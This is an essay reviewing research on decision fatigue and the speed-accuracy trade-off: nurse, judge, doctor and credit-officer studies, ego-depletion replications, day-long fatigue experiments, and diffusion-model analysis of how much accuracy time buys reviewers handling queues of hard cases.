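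All of these effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 4, nurses at the end of their shift rated calls 0.07 points higher than nurses who had just arrived. Contrary to the prediction, nurses gave slightly lower ratings and used defaults less before a break than after it. The team also examined two outcomes about which it had made no prediction. Nurses consulted colleagues or outside experts about equally often whether or not they were expected to be tired. Their calls were slightly longer before a break but slightly shorter at the end of a shift.

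A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. The value of 22 means the results are 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it raises urgency ratings. The team had decided beforehand to treat a Bayes factor above 10 as conclusive, and all four tests exceeded that threshold.

The ratios for the overlap probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers have to specify how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis predicts. Andersson and colleagues describe a very broad assumption, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, although the ratings only run from 0 to 4. A hypothesis that allows for impossibly large effects predicts small ones poorly, so a small estimate counts heavily against it. The team wanted to be able to detect a *d* of 0.2, which is about 0.3 points on the rating scale. With a standard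 deviation of 0.3 instead of 10, a rough recalculation from the published estimate for urgency gives a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is too close to 1 to support either side.

The intervals depend much less on this assumption, so they are a better guide. The target of 0.2 was half the effect found among the surgeons, and the interval for urgency in the overlap ends at 0.10, about a seventh of a point on the scale. A nearly complete shift therefore has at most a small effect on these nurses' ratings. A small effect remains possible, and most of that interval lies in the direction that the fatigue hypothesis predicts.

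The two helpline studies' findings also differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, total time on shift made little or no difference. The findings differ only on breaks, and the Swedish study may have compared stretches of work that were too short. Its rules guaranteed only five calls in a row before a break, which takes less than an hour at the median call length of 6.6 minutes. The Scottish nurses worked for more than two hours between breaks on average. If tiredness takes that long to build up, the Swedish study could have missed it. Its breaks also had to be inferred from gaps between calls, some of which may have been spent on paperwork.

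### Too many ways to find fatigue

Andersson and colleagues argue that the main problem with earlier research is flexible analysis. Researchers can measure fatigue by the clock, the number of cases or the time since a break, and they can choose among many kinds of decision and many pairs of hours to compare. They can also decide after seeing the results which direction of change counts as fatigue. If they try enough combinations, some will fit the theory of decision fatigue even if fatigue has no effect.

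In the army clinics, doctors granted fewer sick notes and made somewhat more emergency referrals as the day went on. Gutman and colleagues interpret both changes as fatigue, arguing that tired doctors avoid the effort of granting time off and prefer the safety of sending a patient to hospital. But fatigue could explain the opposite results just as easily, since a tired doctor might sign a sick note to end the visit quickly and might fail to recognise an emergency. One study in Choudhury and Saravanan's review did find that emergency doctors admitted fewer patients to hospital late in their shifts, and Choudhury and Saravanan attribute this to fatigue as well.

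Earlier research did offer a prediction for two of the outcomes in the army clinics. In an American study of 21,867 visits for respiratory infections, which the review also covers, the odds that a doctor would prescribe antibiotics were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than at its start. The army doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of such patients between 8am and 9am and 8.8% between 4pm and 5pm, with no consistent trend in between. Referrals for back X-rays showed no consistent trend either. The evidence for fatigue was therefore weakest for the two outcomes that the researchers had the least freedom to interpret.

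A large sample does not solve this problem. With two million visits, even the difference between emergency referral rates of 2.4% at 1pm and 3.0% at 4pm is far greater than chance would produce. This shows that visits end differently at different hours, but not that the doctors were tired. Publishing the predictions before analysing the data does help, because researchers can then no longer choose the outcome and direction afterwards. According to Andersson and colleagues, few studies of decision fatigue have done this.

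Reviews can make the evidence look more consistent than it is. Choudhury and Saravanan started with 1,027 articles and kept 23, of which 13 were about healthcare. Their review is useful for showing the range of people studied, including librarians, parents and institutional investors. But they selected articles that mainly discussed decision fatigue or a decline in performance after repeated decisions, which favours studies with positive results. They cite the Swedish study in their introduction, but it is not among the 23. They list the arraignment study under erroneous decisions, even though it found small and inconsistent effects and did not measure errors. They also list a study of emergency doctors under ineffective decision-making, although they report elsewhere that it found no effect of time on shift. The number of studies in such a list is therefore a poor measure of how strong the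 evidence is.

Despite their own results, Shroff and Vamvourellis believe that decision fatigue is real, because it seems unlikely to them that all the careful field studies are mistaken. Their argument is weaker because many of those studies share a weakness, which is that the cases may change over the day in ways nobody recorded. Order can also affect decisions for reasons other than tiredness. Andersson and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Plonsky and others on legal decisions as evidence against fatigue, and its title attributes the effects of order to motivation.

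Most of the other studies infer decision fatigue from clock time. Better measurement is possible but takes a lot of work. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* followed five intensive-care doctors through 38 twelve-hour shifts in late 2025, recording their decisions as they made them and asking them three times a shift about decision fatigue and, separately, sleepiness. With only five doctors, the study is exploratory.

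### Were the later decisions worse?

Allan and colleagues could not tell whether the additional referrals were unnecessary, and some may have been for patients whose illnesses a more rested nurse would have missed.

The bank's credit officers ruled on requests for easier terms from business customers who had trouble meeting their payments. Approving a request costs the bank money, but less than it would lose if the customer stopped paying. Baer and Schnall estimated that the officers would have approved another 569 requests in the month if they had always decided as they did before 11am. They then used repayment data for the following 12 months to estimate that about 32 more customers would have repaid, and that the bank would have collected another $509,023.

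This figure depends on the assumption that approval itself made customers more likely to repay. Customers repaid after 52.6% of approvals and 38.7% of refusals, and approval still predicted repayment after the researchers adjusted for the risks in the bank's database. But officers may have noticed signs of financial health missing from the database and approved customers who would have repaid anyway. The total also equals about $16,000 for each additional repayment, although the median loan balance was $3,570. A few large loans probably account for much of the total.

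Earnings forecasts have the advantage that anyone can later check them against actual earnings. Choudhury and Saravanan report that analysts' forecasts became less accurate as they issued more of them in a day, and that the analysts relied more on shortcuts such as following other forecasters. However, another study in the review found that analysts deal with the most important companies first. Their later forecasts may therefore cover companies they follow less closely, which they would forecast less accurately at any time of day.

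### How far this applies to a queue of hard cases

Nearly all of these people worked from mixed queues. The Swedish nurses told about a third of the callers they rated that they could wait, and half of all calls lasted less than seven minutes. Some of the calls must have been easy, and easy calls may let a nurse recover between difficult ones. The Swedish result is the strongest evidence against decision fatigue, but it does not show what would happen to a nurse who had seven hours of difficult calls. The Scottish result has the same limitation. If fatigue caused the drift between breaks, the drift might be faster when every case is hard. It might instead depend on the number of decisions, in which case fewer and longer cases would slow it.

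The bank is an exception. Its algorithm had already decided 64,950 of the month's 95,041 requests, those with fairly straightforward risks, and the officers handled the rest. This is close to a hard-case queue, yet each officer still handled an average of 46 requests a day. For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval was 36% before 11am and about 4 percentage points lower between 1pm and 2pm. It was back to the morning level by 3pm and dropped again after 5pm. The dip shows that decisions can vary over the day in such a queue. But no comparable group of officers also handled the straightforward requests, so Baer and Schnall's data cannot show whether removing those requests made the dip larger or smaller.

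The traffic court results suggest that hard cases could even protect against falling back on a default. At first hearings, which took about a minute, judges dismissed fewer charges as the session went on, but trials, which took one or two hours, showed no such pattern. Hemrajani and Hobert had expected this difference because quick, low-stakes decisions encourage shortcuts, while a trial gives the judge time and a reason to weigh the evidence. However, only 1,793 of the 16,513 charges went to trial, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Judges also make far fewer decisions in a session of two trials than in one of a hundred short hearings. Reviewers in a hard-case queue might have neither the extra time nor the smaller number of decisions if a throughput target requires them to decide dozens of difficult cases a day in a few minutes each.

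## Does a run of hard decisions tire people more than a mixed run?

Field studies of decision fatigue usually measure how many cases or hours came before a decision, but not how hard those cases were. A reviewer in a hard-case queue may decide fewer cases in the same hours, so it matters whether people tire from the number of decisions or from the effort each one takes.

### Three accounts of why effort tires people

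The simplest answer comes from ego depletion theory, which assumes that decisions draw on a limited mental resource. If harder decisions use up more of it, a run of hard cases should exhaust a reviewer faster than a mixed run of the same length. Easy cases would slow the loss but not reverse it, unless they also worked as rest.

The opportunity-cost account explains fatigue without assuming that a resource runs out. People can give careful attention to only one thing at a time, and effort feels unpleasant because they could be using that attention for something better. *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* summarises a well-known version by Robert Kurzban and colleagues, in which people expect less benefit from giving a task their full attention as they gain experience with it. The opportunity cost of continuing then seems to grow, which people feel as fatigue,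 and their performance declines.

The opportunity cost account is less clear about hard work. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, discuss the N-back task, in which people watch a series of letters and indicate whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Suppose the best alternative to the task is daydreaming. If daydreaming is equally attractive whatever N is, a harder version should feel no more costly than an easier one. But if the easier version leaves some room for daydreaming, the harder version has a higher opportunity cost because it takes that room away. Otto and colleagues therefore suspect that opportunity cost is too loosely defined to settle the matter. Easy cases might tire a reviewer less because she can think about something else while closing them, or they might tire her just as much because they are dull.

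Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would rely more on their defaults. They derived this from rational inattention, an economic theory in which taking in information requires mental effort. In the standard model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *p* × exp(*v*/λ), where *p* is how often the person chooses that option across all cases, *v* is how good it would be in this case, and λ is how much effort information takes. As λ rises, the choice depends less on the facts of the case and more on what the person usually chooses.

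In a hypothetical benefits office, a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and fatigue doubles a reviewer's λ from 0.5 to 1. The model gives different results when 30% of the claims in the queue deserve approval than when half do.

| Claims that deserve approval | Reviewer | Deserving claims approved | Undeserving claims refused | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Rested | 70% | 96% | 88% |
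| 30% | Tired | 16% | 97% | 73% |
| 50% | Rested | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | Tired | 73% | 73% | 73% |

When only 30% of claims deserve approval, the tired reviewer refuses nearly everything, because refusal is usually right. In the evenly split queue she has no useful default, so she makes just as many errors but in both directions. Routing may well produce an evenly split queue, since the machine handles the cases whose answers are easiest to predict. A study that measured only a drift towards refusal would then show no effect, even though the reviewer's accuracy had fallen by 15 percentage points.

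However, the theory does not explain why information comes to take more effort to process. Andersson and colleagues assume that fatigue is the cause, so rational inattention alone does not predict that hard cases tire people more than easy ones. It does suggest that hard cases could cause errors without any fatigue. If information about a complicated case takes a lot of effort to process, a reviewer might rely on her expectations even when she is rested.

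### What happened when many laboratories tested ego depletion

Most ego-depletion experiments compare the effects of harder and easier earlier work. One group does a task that requires self-control, another does something less demanding, and then everyone does the same second task. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues found that people who had resisted a plate of chocolates gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle. In 2010, Martin Hagger and others combined 198 tests of the idea and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.6. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough argued in 2015 that journals had published too few of the tests that failed to find the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of about 0.2, which was not clearly different from zero.

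Hagger then helped organise a much stricter test. In 2016, 23 laboratories used a single protocol on about 2,140 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.04. If that estimate is right, the average person in the depleted group did worse than about 52% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two of the theory's main defenders, replied that the replication had used an unsuitable task. The organisers had rejected Baumeister's original procedure, and he had agreed to the replacement only reluctantly. But Vohs later led a separate project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. It found an effect of *d* = 0.06, which is harder to blame on opponents' choice of task.

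Another reply is that the tasks were too short. Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, point out that depleting tasks typically last around ten minutes, which may not be long enough to affect the parts of the brain that control attention. They had failed to produce fatigue effects in less than an hour. This is a reasonable argument for longer experiments, but if ten minutes is too short to tire anyone, the many positive results from ten-minute tasks need another explanation, such as selective publication.

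Some advice to professionals still relies on results of this kind. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, written to improve the meetings where cancer specialists make decisions together, cites a study in which people performed worse after ten minutes of suppressing their emotions.

Short tasks may still affect how willing people are to make an effort. In 2020, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues reported a preregistered study of 686 people. After the depleting task, participants had a lower decision threshold, so they needed less net evidence to decide, but they were no worse at holding back a wrong response. This fits a loss of motivation better than a loss of ability, and suggests that a tired reviewer might close a case too early even if she could still judge it well.

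### A day of hard work compared with a day of easy work

Blain and colleagues divided 58 healthy adults into three groups for an experiment that lasted about as long as a working day. One group spent about six hours on hard tasks, with two ten-minute breaks. They compared letters three places apart in the N-back task and sorted letters by a rule that changed 12 times in each short block. A second group did the same tasks with letters one place apart and a single change of rule. The third group mostly read or played video games.

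About once a minute, participants doing the tasks also chose between some money immediately and a larger sum later. Participants at leisure made the same choices in batches. The researchers had adjusted the sums the day before so that each person would start by taking the immediate money about half the time. They paid out one of the choices, picked at random.

The hard group took the immediate money more often as the day went on, but its preference became clearly different from the starting point only after eight half-hour sessions, or about four and a half hours of work. The easy and leisure groups showed no such drift and did not differ from each other, so Blain and colleagues combined them. The experiment's evidence was weakest for the comparison that matters most for a hard-case queue, between the hard group and the combined group. That difference had a p-value of 0.039 in a one-tailed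 test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

A later experiment from the same Paris laboratory found a similar pattern. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (2022), Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues assigned 24 people to hard versions of these tasks and 16 to easy ones for 6.25 hours. Participants could accept a delay, a harder mental task or a session on an exercise bike in return for more money. They could also choose between a smaller, safer reward and a lottery for a larger one.

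Over the day, the hard group shifted towards options that involved less waiting or less mental or physical effort. The two groups differed in this shift (p = 0.02) but not in how their willingness to gamble changed. Wiehler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that mental control had become harder to exert, since people need it to wait or make an effort but not to accept a risk.

Wiehler and colleagues describe their result as a replication, but it is not independent, and both experiments had small groups. The finding would be more convincing if another laboratory replicated it with more people. According to slides from a 2024 seminar at the Collège de France, a more realistic follow-up, with revision sessions and an exam, was still in preparation.

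Shorter experiments often don't compare a hard run with a mixed one. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work while another group watched relaxing videos. A difference between the groups could come from the difficulty of the work or from doing any work at all.

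### Changed preferences are not errors

Blain and colleagues told their participants that the money choices had no correct answer, so taking a sum today instead of a larger one next month may be impatient, but it is not a mistake. The letter tasks did have correct answers, and the hard group's accuracy on them stayed at around 95% over six hours. There were signs of a tiny decline, but the easy group showed a similar one. Wiehler and colleagues also found no difference between their groups in how accuracy changed over the day.

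Their explanation is that participants earned money for correct answers and so had a reason to keep up the effort, whereas the benefit of thinking hard about a choice between two rewards was less obvious. If the same is true of reviewers, fatigue may affect how much evidence they look for more than how well they read it. A tired benefits officer might understand every document she opens but decide not to open the last three, or escalate a claim to avoid a long phone call. She would then make more errors even though her ability to judge a claim had not changed.

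Wiehler and colleagues found only mixed evidence that people thought less about their choices. The hard group did not choose faster as the day went on, though one would expect them to if they had switched to quick rules of thumb. But their pupils widened less while they were choosing, and wider pupils are a common sign of mental effort.

*Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors* (Taddeini, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025) found that people made more errors after hard work. Twenty-five adults came to the laboratory on two mornings, one for hard tasks and one for easy versions. On the hard morning they had to keep a straight face during funny videos, give false answers to simple questions when a red sign appeared, and respond to colour words printed in the wrong colour. Each morning included two 45-minute blocks of tasks. Before the first block and after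 each one, participants took a fast test in which they pressed a button for most letters but had to hold back for one in ten.

After the hard tasks, the share of letters for which people wrongly pressed the button rose from 39% to 48%. After the easy tasks, it hardly changed, going from 44% to 43%. The change clearly differed between the two mornings, but half of the difference arose because people happened to start the hard morning with an error rate 5 percentage points lower than on the easy morning. They finished the hard morning with a rate 5 points higher. Very fast responses, made in under a fifth of a second, rose along with the errors.

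This is better evidence that hard work causes errors than anything in the day-long experiments, but it concerns a narrow kind of error. The test showed one letter a second and required people to suppress an automatic response, which the hard tasks had also required. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file has time to notice and correct a first impulse.

Self-reported fatigue does not establish whether hard work is more tiring. In the experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, it rose by about the same amount in both groups. The participants did not know that another version of the task existed, so the two groups may have used the rating scale differently. Different use of the scale cannot explain the result of Taddeini and colleagues, whose participants did both versions and still reported similar changes in sleepiness, alertness and effort.

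*Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* found that people reported 25% more fatigue in a hard session of a multitasking test than in an easy one, and about 15% more in two other tasks. But when they repeated a simple baseline task at the end, their fatigue was about the same after both sessions. Hard work may feel more tiring at the time without leaving people more tired for long. Managers should be careful about relying only on reviewers' ratings to measure fatigue.

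### Do easy cases act as rest?

A mixed queue could be less tiring than a queue of only hard cases for two separate reasons. The reviewer faces fewer hard cases per hour, so her work is less demanding overall. The easy cases might also serve as rest, helping her handle the next hard case better than if she had gone straight to it.

None of the experiments above mixed easy and hard items to test this. A test would need three groups with the same number of hard cases: one that works straight through them, one that gets easy cases in between, and one that pauses for the same length of time instead. If easy cases act as rest, the group that gets them should do about as well as the group that pauses.

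In the day-long study by Blain and colleagues, six hours of easy tasks changed people's preferences no more than a day of mostly reading and playing games. Easy work therefore seems to add little fatigue of this kind, but this does not show that it relieves existing fatigue. Some of the leisure group also did one half-hour session of hard tasks in the middle of the day, and the group's preferences did not drift. However, a single hard session is a much lighter load than a mixed queue. The hard-task group's preferences changed despite two ten-minute breaks, so it is doubtful that a two-minute easy case would restore much.

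Brain measurements by Wiehler and colleagues are more suggestive but harder to interpret. They measured glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other, and expected hard work to make it build up in a region at the front of the brain that helps control attention. By the end of the day, the hard group did have more glutamate there than the easy group, but mainly because the concentration had unexpectedly fallen in the easy group. The researchers suggest that everyone started with a high level because the scanner and the instructions were new, and that the brain could clear the excess during easy work. If they are right, people might partly recover while doing easy tasks. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the study cannot show that glutamate causes fatigue.

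Mixing cases could also have a drawback. Otto and colleagues note that people prefer to avoid switching between tasks, and one of the tasks in the Paris experiments was hard because the rule kept changing. Easy cases may give a reviewer some relief if they follow the same rules as the hard ones, but if they come from a policy area with different rules, she may have to work to adjust each time she switches.

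Easy work may also cause lapses. In the study by Taddeini and colleagues, participants missed 4.2% of the letters that required a button press after the easy tasks, compared with 2.8% before. There was no such increase after the hard tasks. The researchers think people had become less engaged, and a brain signal related to attention also weakened after the easy tasks. However, the increase is small, and reported motivation fell by similar amounts on both mornings. If boredom has the same effect on reviewers, removing easy cases could prevent some missed problems but make the remaining work more tiring.

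### From letter tasks to case files

None of the studies of nurses, judges, doctors and credit officers compared a run of hard cases with a mixed run over the same hours. The experiments that varied difficulty over time used volunteers and artificial tasks. They make it plausible that several hours of hard work reduce people's willingness to make an effort, but they don't show that a professional's decisions get worse.

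The hard cases that routing leaves for reviewers may also differ in how tiring they are. Otto and colleagues point out that a task can be difficult without taking much effort, such as making out a degraded image. A reviewer could therefore be likely to misjudge a blurred X-ray without finding it especially tiring, while a claim with sixty pages of bank statements might be tiring but unlikely to end in an error. Reviewers would probably tire faster in a queue of long claims than in a queue of blurred X-rays, even if the machine had been equally uncertain about both.

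The pace of work differs too. In the experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, a new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds in both the hard and the easy version, so the hard group had to do more mental work in the same time. A reviewer who gets the 20 minutes a hard case needs may do no more work per minute than she did in a mixed queue. If her employer keeps the old throughput target, she has to fit more thinking into each minute, which is closer to what the hard group did.

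## How much accuracy does time buy on easy and on hard cases?

Reviewers who have to hurry make more mistakes on the same cases, even if they never tire, an effect called the speed-accuracy trade-off. The number of extra mistakes depends on how quickly the evidence in a case points to the right answer. Psychologists often analyse the trade-off with the diffusion model, which gives exact formulas for simple decisions between two options.

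### The diffusion model

Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether a claimant lives alone. She goes through the file item by item and keeps a running balance of the evidence. An electricity bill in one name moves the balance towards yes, and a second name on the lease moves it back. Some items mislead her, but on average the balance moves towards the right answer. She decides once it has moved far enough in either direction.

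In the model, evidence strength (*A*), also called the drift rate, is the average speed at which the balance of evidence moves towards the right answer. Noise (*c*) is how much the balance fluctuates. The decision threshold (*z*) is how much net evidence she requires, so she answers yes when the balance reaches +*z* and no when it reaches −*z*. The case and her skill determine *A* and *c*, but she can choose *z*. With a higher threshold, a few misleading items are less likely to lead her to the wrong answer, but she takes longer to decide.

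*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, shows that this procedure is the most accurate at a given speed for a choice between two options. The model therefore describes a reviewer who uses her time perfectly, and real reviewers may do worse.

If the balance starts at zero, the error rate *E* and the mean decision time *T* are as follows. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* uses equivalent formulas.

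*E* = 1 / (1 + exp(2*Az*/*c*²))

*T* = (*z*/*A*) × tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. To find out how much time a given accuracy requires, *z* has to drop out of the equations. Rearranging the first formula gives *Az*/*c*² = ½ ln((1 − *E*)/*E*), and it follows that tanh(*Az*/*c*²) = 1 − 2*E*. Putting both into the second formula gives:

*T* = *c*²(1 − 2*E*) ln((1 − *E*)/*E*) / (2*A*²)

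For a fixed error rate, the time needed to decide a case is proportional to 1/*A*², where *A* is the strength of the evidence. A case with half the evidence strength therefore takes four times as long to decide with the same accuracy.

### Twelve minutes or five

Suppose a reviewer averages 12 minutes on hard cases of one kind and gets 10% of them wrong. With *c* = 1 and time in minutes, the last formula gives an evidence strength of about 0.27. If her employer cuts the average to 5 minutes, she has to lower her threshold from about 4.1 to 2.4, and her error rate rises to about 22%. If she averages 2 minutes on easy cases and also gets 10% of them wrong, their evidence strength is about 0.66, which is √6 (about 2.4) times as great. The same formula gives her error rate on both kinds of case at other speeds.

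| Average time per case | Errors on hard cases | Errors on easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% | 19% |
| 2 minutes | 31% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 22% | 1% |
| 12 minutes | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 20 minutes | 4% | Under 0.01% |

The first minute helps more on an easy case, where it reduces errors from 50% (guessing) to 19%, than on a hard case, where it reduces them to 37%. Later minutes help more on a hard case. Going from 5 minutes to 12 prevents about 12 errors in every 100 hard cases but only one in every 100 easy ones. In a mixed queue, a reviewer who is behind schedule can save time on easy cases with few extra errors, provided she was spending more time on them than they needed. If every case in the queue is hard, she can only save time on hard cases, where cutting it adds the most errors.

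Hard cases take longer even if the reviewer makes no extra effort to get them right, because the balance of evidence moves more slowly. If she keeps the threshold that gives 10% errors on easy cases, she will spend 2.6 minutes on each hard case, compared with 2 on each easy one, and get 29% of the hard cases wrong. A manager who sees handling time rise by 30% after routing might conclude that reviewers have adjusted to the harder work, but they would need six times as long to be as accurate as before.

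The times in the table are averages, and the times for individual cases vary a good deal. The reviewer decides some hard cases in two minutes because the evidence happens to be clear from the start, and uses the time she saves on others. If she had to spend exactly five minutes on every hard case and then choose the likelier answer, she would get about 27% wrong instead of 22%. In the model, a target for the average time therefore leads to fewer errors than a fixed time for each case.

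### When counting correct decisions rewards guessing

A natural way to choose between speed and accuracy is to maximise the reward rate, which in most of these experiments is the number of correct decisions per unit of time. This equals (1 − *E*)/(*T* + *D*), where *D* is the time between one decision and the start of the next case. If the reviewer needs a minute to open each case and record her decision, an hour of hard cases could go as follows.

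| Average time on the evidence | Cases decided per hour | Correct | Wrong | Net value if each error cancels four correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 60 | 30 | 30 | −90 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 | −1 |
| 12 minutes | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.5 | +2 |

When cases are very hard, a reviewer who guesses makes many more correct decisions in the same time than one who deliberates, because deliberation takes so long to become more accurate than a coin flip. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* describes the general pattern. When the evidence is very weak, collecting more of it hardly improves on chance, so the threshold that maximises the reward rate approaches zero and the error rate approaches 50%. The best threshold is also low for very easy cases, since a little evidence settles them, and it is highest for cases of intermediate difficulty.

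The short gap between cases also favours guessing. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, point out that as the gap shrinks towards zero, faster decisions produce more correct answers in a given time, even if they are no more accurate than chance. A long gap favours more thought, because a few extra minutes add relatively little to the total time per case.

Correct decisions per hour is the wrong measure for most review work because it favors guessing, which no agency would want. The last column of the table instead subtracts four correct decisions for each error. By that measure, guessing does great harm, five-minute decisions do slightly more harm than good, and only 12-minute decisions are worth making. The best speed therefore depends as much on how much harm errors do as on how difficult the cases are.

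Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, tested whether people learn to guess when guessing earns them more. Participants watched a canoe move left or right in half-second steps and had to decide which side it would reach. Each step had a 65% chance of going toward the correct side on easy trials and a 51% chance on hard ones. A coloured face showed in advance whether a trial would be easy or hard. The experiment had 40 one-minute blocks, so slow decisions left time for fewer trials. Participants earned a dollar for every 1,000 coins they collected.

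The best threshold was about 155 pixels (between three and four steps) from the centre on easy trials and zero on hard trials. On a hard trial, waiting until the canoe was three steps from the centre would take 4.5 seconds on average and raise accuracy only from 50% to 53%. Reaching the same distance on an easy trial would take under 4 seconds and give about 86% accuracy. But a decision won or lost only 1 coin on hard trials, compared with 20 on easy ones, so the experiment does not show that weak evidence alone justifies guessing. In a review queue, the hard cases may well have the highest stakes.

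On average, participants lowered their thresholds on hard trials as the experiment went on. But 12 of the 26 in the analysis had still not learned to guess by the last five blocks, although they knew which trials were hard and saw the result of every decision.

The value of a minute also depends on what else the reviewer could do with it. *Learning to maximize reward rate*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2014), shows that when different kinds of case arrive mixed together, the best threshold for one kind depends on all the others. If the other cases bring large rewards quickly, it can be worth deciding the slow ones faster, with more errors.

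Routing easy cases away from a reviewer can therefore be a reason for her to work more slowly on the hard ones. In an example using the hard and easy cases from the first table, there is a minute between cases and each error cancels four correct decisions. If half the cases are easy and the reviewer can tell which, she does best to spend an average of about 9 minutes on a hard case and accept 15% errors. If every case is hard, she does best to spend about 15 minutes and accept 7% errors. She gains less by hurrying because the next case is never an easy one that she can quickly get right.

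### Should a reviewer lower her standards as a case drags on?

A reviewer with a constant threshold spends the most time on cases whose evidence favours neither side. With the threshold that gives 12 minutes and 10% errors on the hard case, she would spend an average of 16.5 minutes on such a case and be equally likely to decide either way. If she recognised these cases at once, she could guess or escalate them. She usually recognises them only by working on them, so it might make sense to require less evidence the longer she spends on a case.

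*Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) explains that whether the threshold of evidence for making a decision should change over time depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a person watches a series of arrows, each of which points in the right direction 70% of the time. If she has seen two more up arrows than down arrows, "up" is the right answer with a probability of 84%, whether she has seen two arrows or twenty. When all cases are equally difficult, elapsed time adds no information, so a constant threshold is best.

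Now suppose that on half the trials the arrows are worthless and point each way equally often. After two arrows, a lead of two gives "up" a 69% chance of being right. After twenty arrows, the same lead gives it only a 57% chance, because useful arrows would probably have produced a bigger lead by then. More arrows are unlikely to help and the next trial may be easier, so the best policy is to lower the threshold over time and eventually guess.

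This reasoning holds only if some cases are extremely hard or impossible. If the hard cases are only moderately hard, a long wait means that the case probably needs more evidence than an easy one and that the evidence is worth collecting. The best threshold then stays level or rises slightly. A queue of hard cases could be of either kind, since a machine can assign equally low confidence to a long file and a blurred X-ray, and the right response to a slow case depends on which kind of queue it is in.

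Malhotra and colleagues ran six experiments, each with 24 participants, to test whether people adjust in this way. In the first, participants guided a Pacman figure up or down at each fork in a path to find money. A new arrow suggesting which way to go appeared every 0.2 seconds, and participants could watch as many as they liked before choosing. Each game lasted a fixed four or five minutes, with a delay of 3 seconds after a correct choice and 10 seconds after a wrong one. In some games all the arrows were 70% reliable, in some they were worthless, and in others the two kinds of trial were mixed and unlabeled. Because the researchers knew which arrows each person had seen, they could estimate how much evidence that person required at each moment.

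As the theory predicts, participants lowered their thresholds more steeply in the mixed games than in the games with only reliable arrows. But they also lowered them in the reliable-arrow games, where a constant threshold would have earned more. Four further experiments used different cues, speeds and delays. The difference between the two kinds of game appeared in three of them and was too small to be clear in the fourth.

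Participants were also slow to give up on worthless evidence. They knew which games had useless arrows and that they could guess immediately. In the first experiment, they still watched for about a second before choosing, compared with 1.4 seconds in the games with reliable arrows. In one of the faster experiments, they looked at an average of 8.4 cues when the cues were worthless and 6.7 when they were informative.

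The sixth experiment is the most relevant to a queue of hard cases. Cues were 90% reliable on easy trials and 60% reliable on hard ones, so no trial was impossible. In games with only hard trials, a constant threshold was best, but participants lowered theirs as each trial went on. In mixed games, they kept their thresholds roughly constant. The difference was modest (*p* = 0.034), but it suggests that people who face only hard cases may lose patience with a slow one even when more evidence would help.

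Malhotra and colleagues think lowering the threshold may be a sensible precaution for someone unsure of the best policy. In these games, lowering it too fast lost a little money, far less than raising it did. If errors in a review queue are expensive, however, lowering the threshold too fast could be the more expensive mistake.

It is also unclear how generally people grow impatient during a decision. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Of monkeys and men* and found it mixed. Many of the studies had not varied the rewards, so they could not show that people were trying to maximise them. When their team compared models across a large collection of earlier data, whether a falling or a constant threshold fitted better depended on details of the experiment, such as how much practice people had.

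The benefit of a falling threshold can also be small. In a second canoe experiment, Khodadadi and colleagues removed the coloured faces, so participants could not know in advance whether a trial was hard. The best policy was a single falling threshold, but it would have earned only about 3% more than a simpler policy, in which a person first judges whether the trial is easy and then picks a constant threshold to match. The simpler policy better described the behaviour of at least 17 of the 20 participants. Many of them mistook more than half of the hard trials for easy ones. A reviewer who skims a file to decide how much time to spend on it could make the same mistake.

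### Are people too slow or too fast?

Most experiments on reward rate have found that people are too cautious and would earn more by deciding faster and accepting more errors. Evans and colleagues list six earlier studies that reached this conclusion to some degree. In one of them, by Balci and others, people came close to the best speed when the evidence was strong but took too long when it was weak.

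Evans and colleagues suspected that the experiments' design was partly responsible. The next trial usually began within a second or two, so very hasty decisions brought the highest reward. They gave 80 psychology students a task that rewarded more care. The students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving to the upper left or upper right, with 20% of the dots moving together at any moment. The next trial began 0.8 seconds after a correct answer but 2.6 seconds after a wrong one. The students completed 20 blocks of 60 trials and were told to win as many points per minute as they could.

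At first the students were too cautious, as in earlier studies. By the second half of the experiment, their average threshold was close to the best one, but individual students varied widely. Of the 79 students in the analysis, 24 were too cautious, 24 were too hasty, and 21 were close to the optimum. The remaining 10 did not clearly fit any group.

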